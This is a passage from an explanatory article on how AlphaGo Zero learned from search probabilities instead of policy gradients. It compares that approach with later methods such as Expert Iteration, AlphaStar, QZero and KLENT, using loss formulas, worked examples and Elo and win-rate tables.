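3. When the game ended, the program stored every position with its search probabilities π and the final result z, which was +1 or −1 for the player to move.
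4. Training adjusted the network to predict both π and z.
5. A new network took over the self-play games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current one. An equally strong network would pass this test about 2% of the time.

Training minimized the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities p match the search's probabilities π. The third, with c = 0.0001, discourages large weights θ, which helps prevent memorization.

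The middle term is the loss DeepMind used to imitate humans, with the search's probabilities in place of a human's move. Minimizing it changes each move's logit in proportion to π_a − p_a, so the change is zero when the two probabilities are equal.

Suppose the position with three moves arises at move 20 of a game. The AlphaGo Zero paper doesn't give the exploration constant, so assume that it was 5, as in the match against Fan Hui, and that each move's average result stays the same throughout the search.

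| Move | Average result | Policy before | Simulations | Search probability | Push on logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | +0.10 | 0.40 | about 820 | 0.51 | +0.11 |
| Second | +0.08 | 0.40 | about 680 | 0.43 | +0.03 |
| Third | −0.20 | 0.20 | about 100 | 0.06 | −0.14 |

All three pushes are in the right direction after a single search, whether or not the program wins the game. If it loses after playing the second move, policy gradient training would lower that move's probability, but AlphaGo Zero's training still raises it slightly. The second move also keeps a 43% share because it is almost as good as the first.

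This breadth doesn't last if the same position keeps coming up. Once the policy has learned 0.51, 0.43 and 0.06, the next search starts from those priors and favors the first move a little more. After ten rounds, the first two moves would be at about 83% and 17%, and the third would have almost nothing. Jang notes in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that the search's probabilities are usually more concentrated than the policy's. The description of AlphaGo Zero uses the same symbol, π, for the probability of playing each move and for the training target. Read literally, this means that after move 30 the target put all its probability on the most visited move.

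AlphaGo Zero's advantage over policy gradient training therefore probably came from having a separate training target for each position, not from that target always being broad. Each target was based on hundreds of evaluations of each serious move, so the policy was much less likely to drop a good move by accident. The value output still learned from one result per game, but the noise in those results reached the policy only through the search, which averages over many positions.

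The method does depend on accurate values. Jang points out that a search guided by bad values can recommend worse moves than the policy it started from. For example, if a program always resigns lost games, it may stop learning how finished positions are scored, and the error spreads back through the search. He suggests playing some games to the end. AlphaGo Zero did this in 10% of its games, although DeepMind said this was to check how often the program resigned games it could have won.

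### How strong AlphaGo Zero became

The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. AlphaGo Zero overtook the Lee Sedol version after 36 hours. After 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0, with the same two hours per side as in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four TPUs, while its opponent used 48 TPUs across many machines.

DeepMind trained a network of the same design on human games, and it predicted human moves with 60.4% accuracy. It was the stronger player at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. Both players used search, so the result reflects how well the networks guide a search, not only how well they play without one.

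On professional games, the imitation network predicted 54.3% of moves and AlphaGo Zero's network only 49.0%, but AlphaGo Zero's network was better at predicting the winner, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207. A much stronger program can therefore have a policy that plays less like a human, so the 2015 search's gain from the imitation policy didn't come from resemblance to humans as such.

A second run used a network about twice as deep and lasted 40 days, with 29 million games. DeepMind rated the result against its earlier programs, with five seconds a move:

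| Program | Training of the policy | Hardware in the tournament | Elo rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero, no search | Its own search | Not stated | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui version | Human moves | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | Larger network, similar method | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human moves, then its own search | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Its own search | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

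Without any search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated only 89 Elo points below the full program that beat Fan Hui, which implies it would win about 37% of games between them. Adding search raised its rating by 2,130 points, so the policy was both very strong in raw play and an excellent guide to search.

Master won 60 online games in a row against top professionals in January 2017. It used the same learning method, network design and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but its training started from human games and it kept the handcrafted input features and rollouts. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11 in a match with two hours per player.

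### What else changed besides the training target

AlphaGo Zero doesn't show that policy gradient training caused the weak result in 2015, because DeepMind changed several other things at the same time.

The new network design accounted for a large part of AlphaGo Zero's improvement. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same two million games from AlphaGo Zero's first run and used each in the same search. Replacing the old design with a residual network, in which shortcuts carry information past some layers, added over 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. The final AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points above the version that played Lee Sedol. The two gains may not simply add together, but they leave less of the improvement attributable to the training target than the 100–0 score suggests.

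The difference in computation was even larger. In 2015, the self-play policy chose each move with one network evaluation. AlphaGo Zero used up to 1,600 per move and played almost four times as many games in its first training run. If the games were about equally long, it used roughly 6,000 times as many network evaluations to produce its training data. Policy-gradient training with 6,000 times as many games would also have been much less affected by noise.

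The match against the imitation network avoids some of these problems, because both networks had the same design and used a similar search. But neither learned by policy gradient, and they trained on very different amounts of data, about 160,000 human games for the imitation network and 4.9 million self-play games for the other. The match shows that learning from search can beat imitation, but not whether it beats policy-gradient training under equal conditions.

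The 89–11 result is also weak evidence that human data holds a program back. AlphaGo Zero and Master differed in input features and rollouts as well as starting points, and the AlphaGo Zero paper doesn't give the length of Master's training.

### Direct comparisons of the two targets

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) compared the two methods more directly in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, which introduced Expert Iteration. In this method, as in AlphaGo Zero, a tree search finds good moves, a network learns to predict them, and the network then guides the next search. Expert Iteration outperformed REINFORCE, the type of policy gradient training AlphaGo used, at training a network to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. This supports the claim that networks learn better from search than from policy gradients, although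 Hex is simpler than Go and the result doesn't show how well a REINFORCE policy would have worked as a source of priors.

Jang came close to such a test when he rebuilt AlphaGo. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's study cards for his interview, he used search to choose moves in self-play but trained the policy only on the moves from games it won. The policy's win rate against KataGo stopped improving at about 50%. Jang reports in *AutoGo*, the project's published code, that his best model wins 77% of its games against a recent KataGo release.

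These figures don't come from a controlled comparison, since neither account gives the search settings for both sides and the two opponents may have been different versions of KataGo. Learning only from wins, which means scoring a win as 1 and a loss as 0, is also noisier than AlphaGo's method. In an even game, it gives the same average update as scoring them as +½ and −½, but with twice the variance. AlphaGo's scores of +1 and −1 were also centered on zero, so its training avoided that extra noise.

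The choice of target also depends on whether search is possible. Jang notes that searching ahead is hard in the video game StarCraft II, where players can't see everything and a program can't easily simulate what comes next. DeepMind's program AlphaStar therefore chose its actions without a tree search. Vinyals and colleagues (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019) first trained it to imitate human players, then trained it by reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation policy. Without the human data, the program was much weaker.

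So human data remained very valuable in a setting without search, even though AlphaGo Zero did better without human data. This is probably partly because a StarCraft program that starts from nothing rarely stumbles on a sensible strategy. AlphaGo's self-play stage had no similar penalty to keep the policy near the human moves it started from. But AlphaStar's test measured how well the policy played, so it doesn't show whether such a penalty would have given AlphaGo's search better priors.

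### Learning without search

Recent work suggests that programs trained without search can do well at Go if they handle the noise in game results differently, so learning from those results may not have been the whole problem.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained QZero on the full-sized board without human games or search. Training used a form of Q-learning with an entropy bonus and took five months on seven GPUs. The network reached 5 dan on an online server by playing the move with the highest estimated value, and they estimate this rank as 2,000 to 2,100 Elo. They put AlphaGo without search at about 2,200, but the imitation policy's published rating was 1,517, and online server ratings don't convert exactly to DeepMind's scale.

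QZero also shows why game results are useful despite the noise. At the start of training, the estimates that Q-learning learns from are random. In three attempts to start from these estimates, the network collapsed to giving every move the same value. When Liu and Wang trained it on final results first, it started successfully all three times.

On small games, learning from estimates can work better than learning from final results. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) trained a value network to match the value of the best next position, again without search. They compared it with their own version of AlphaZero, whose value network learns from final results. In Connect Four and Hex on a 7 by 7 board, where a solver can supply the correct values, their network's values were substantially more accurate. Search still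 helped turn good values into good moves.

They also kept the priors and search of an AlphaZero-style program and replaced only its value network with theirs. The program became stronger in Othello and 9 by 9 Go, so the improvement must have come from the values. Swapping only the priors in the same way would help to explain AlphaGo's result, because it would show how each training method affects a policy's usefulness in search.

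The closest evidence on policies comes from Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. Their program, KLENT, trains without search, but its network estimates the result of every legal move, not only the one it played. From these estimates Q and the current policy p, it computes a new policy

p′_a ∝ e^((Q_a + β log p_a) / (α + β))

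and trains the network to predict it. The weight β, set to 0.1, keeps the new policy close to the old one, and α, set to 0.03, rewards entropy. In the position with three moves, one such update would change the probabilities from 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 to 0.52, 0.45 and 0.03, close to what the search recommended. If the estimates stayed the same, repeated updates would settle at about 66% for the first move and 34% for the second. The policy would never abandon the second move, as AlphaGo's training would push it to do.

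KLENT reached a 50% win rate against a set of fixed opponents with 75 million evaluations of game positions. The best rival that trained with search, Gumbel AlphaZero, needed 300 million. Gumbel AlphaZero is a variant of AlphaZero designed for small searches. KLENT also learned faster on average than PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. These figures are for play without search, averaged over five board games.

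Ota and colleagues then added search during play. Each program had trained on a budget of 800 million evaluations, and every player ran 800 simulations a move. The table gives the programs' win rates against the same fixed opponents.

| Game | AlphaZero | Gumbel AlphaZero | KLENT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal Shogi | 31% | 67% | 63% |
| Gardner Chess | 64% | 70% | 81% |
| Go, 9 by 9 | 7% | 37% | 89% |
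| Hex | 8% | 47% | 98% |
| Othello | 51% | 47% | 55% |
| Average | 32.2% | 53.6% | 77.2% |

KLENT's policy guided search well even though it had never learned from a search. The table doesn't separate the effect of the priors from that of the value estimates, since KLENT supplied both. The equal budget also favors KLENT, because a program that searches during training plays far fewer games for the same number of evaluations. Ota and colleagues don't claim that KLENT would still win with the computing power DeepMind had. In a separate test on the full-sized Go board, without search at playing time, KLENT learned about as efficiently as AlphaZero.

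Experiments that removed parts of KLENT bear on both narrowness and noise. Without the entropy reward, KLENT performed clearly worse in all five games. In Animal Shogi, its win rate rose to 75% and then declined, while the policy's entropy dropped almost to zero. KLENT normally learns its values from a blend of the final result and its own later estimates. When it learned only from the final result, it did worse, especially in Go and Hex.

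AlphaGo's self-play stage had neither an entropy reward nor a blend of this kind. KLENT's results suggest that these omissions, more than the absence of search during training, could have made the self-play policy a poor source of priors. But those results come from programs that started from random play and used smaller networks. AlphaGo's self-play stage started from a policy trained on human moves and lasted one day, so the same changes might have helped it less.
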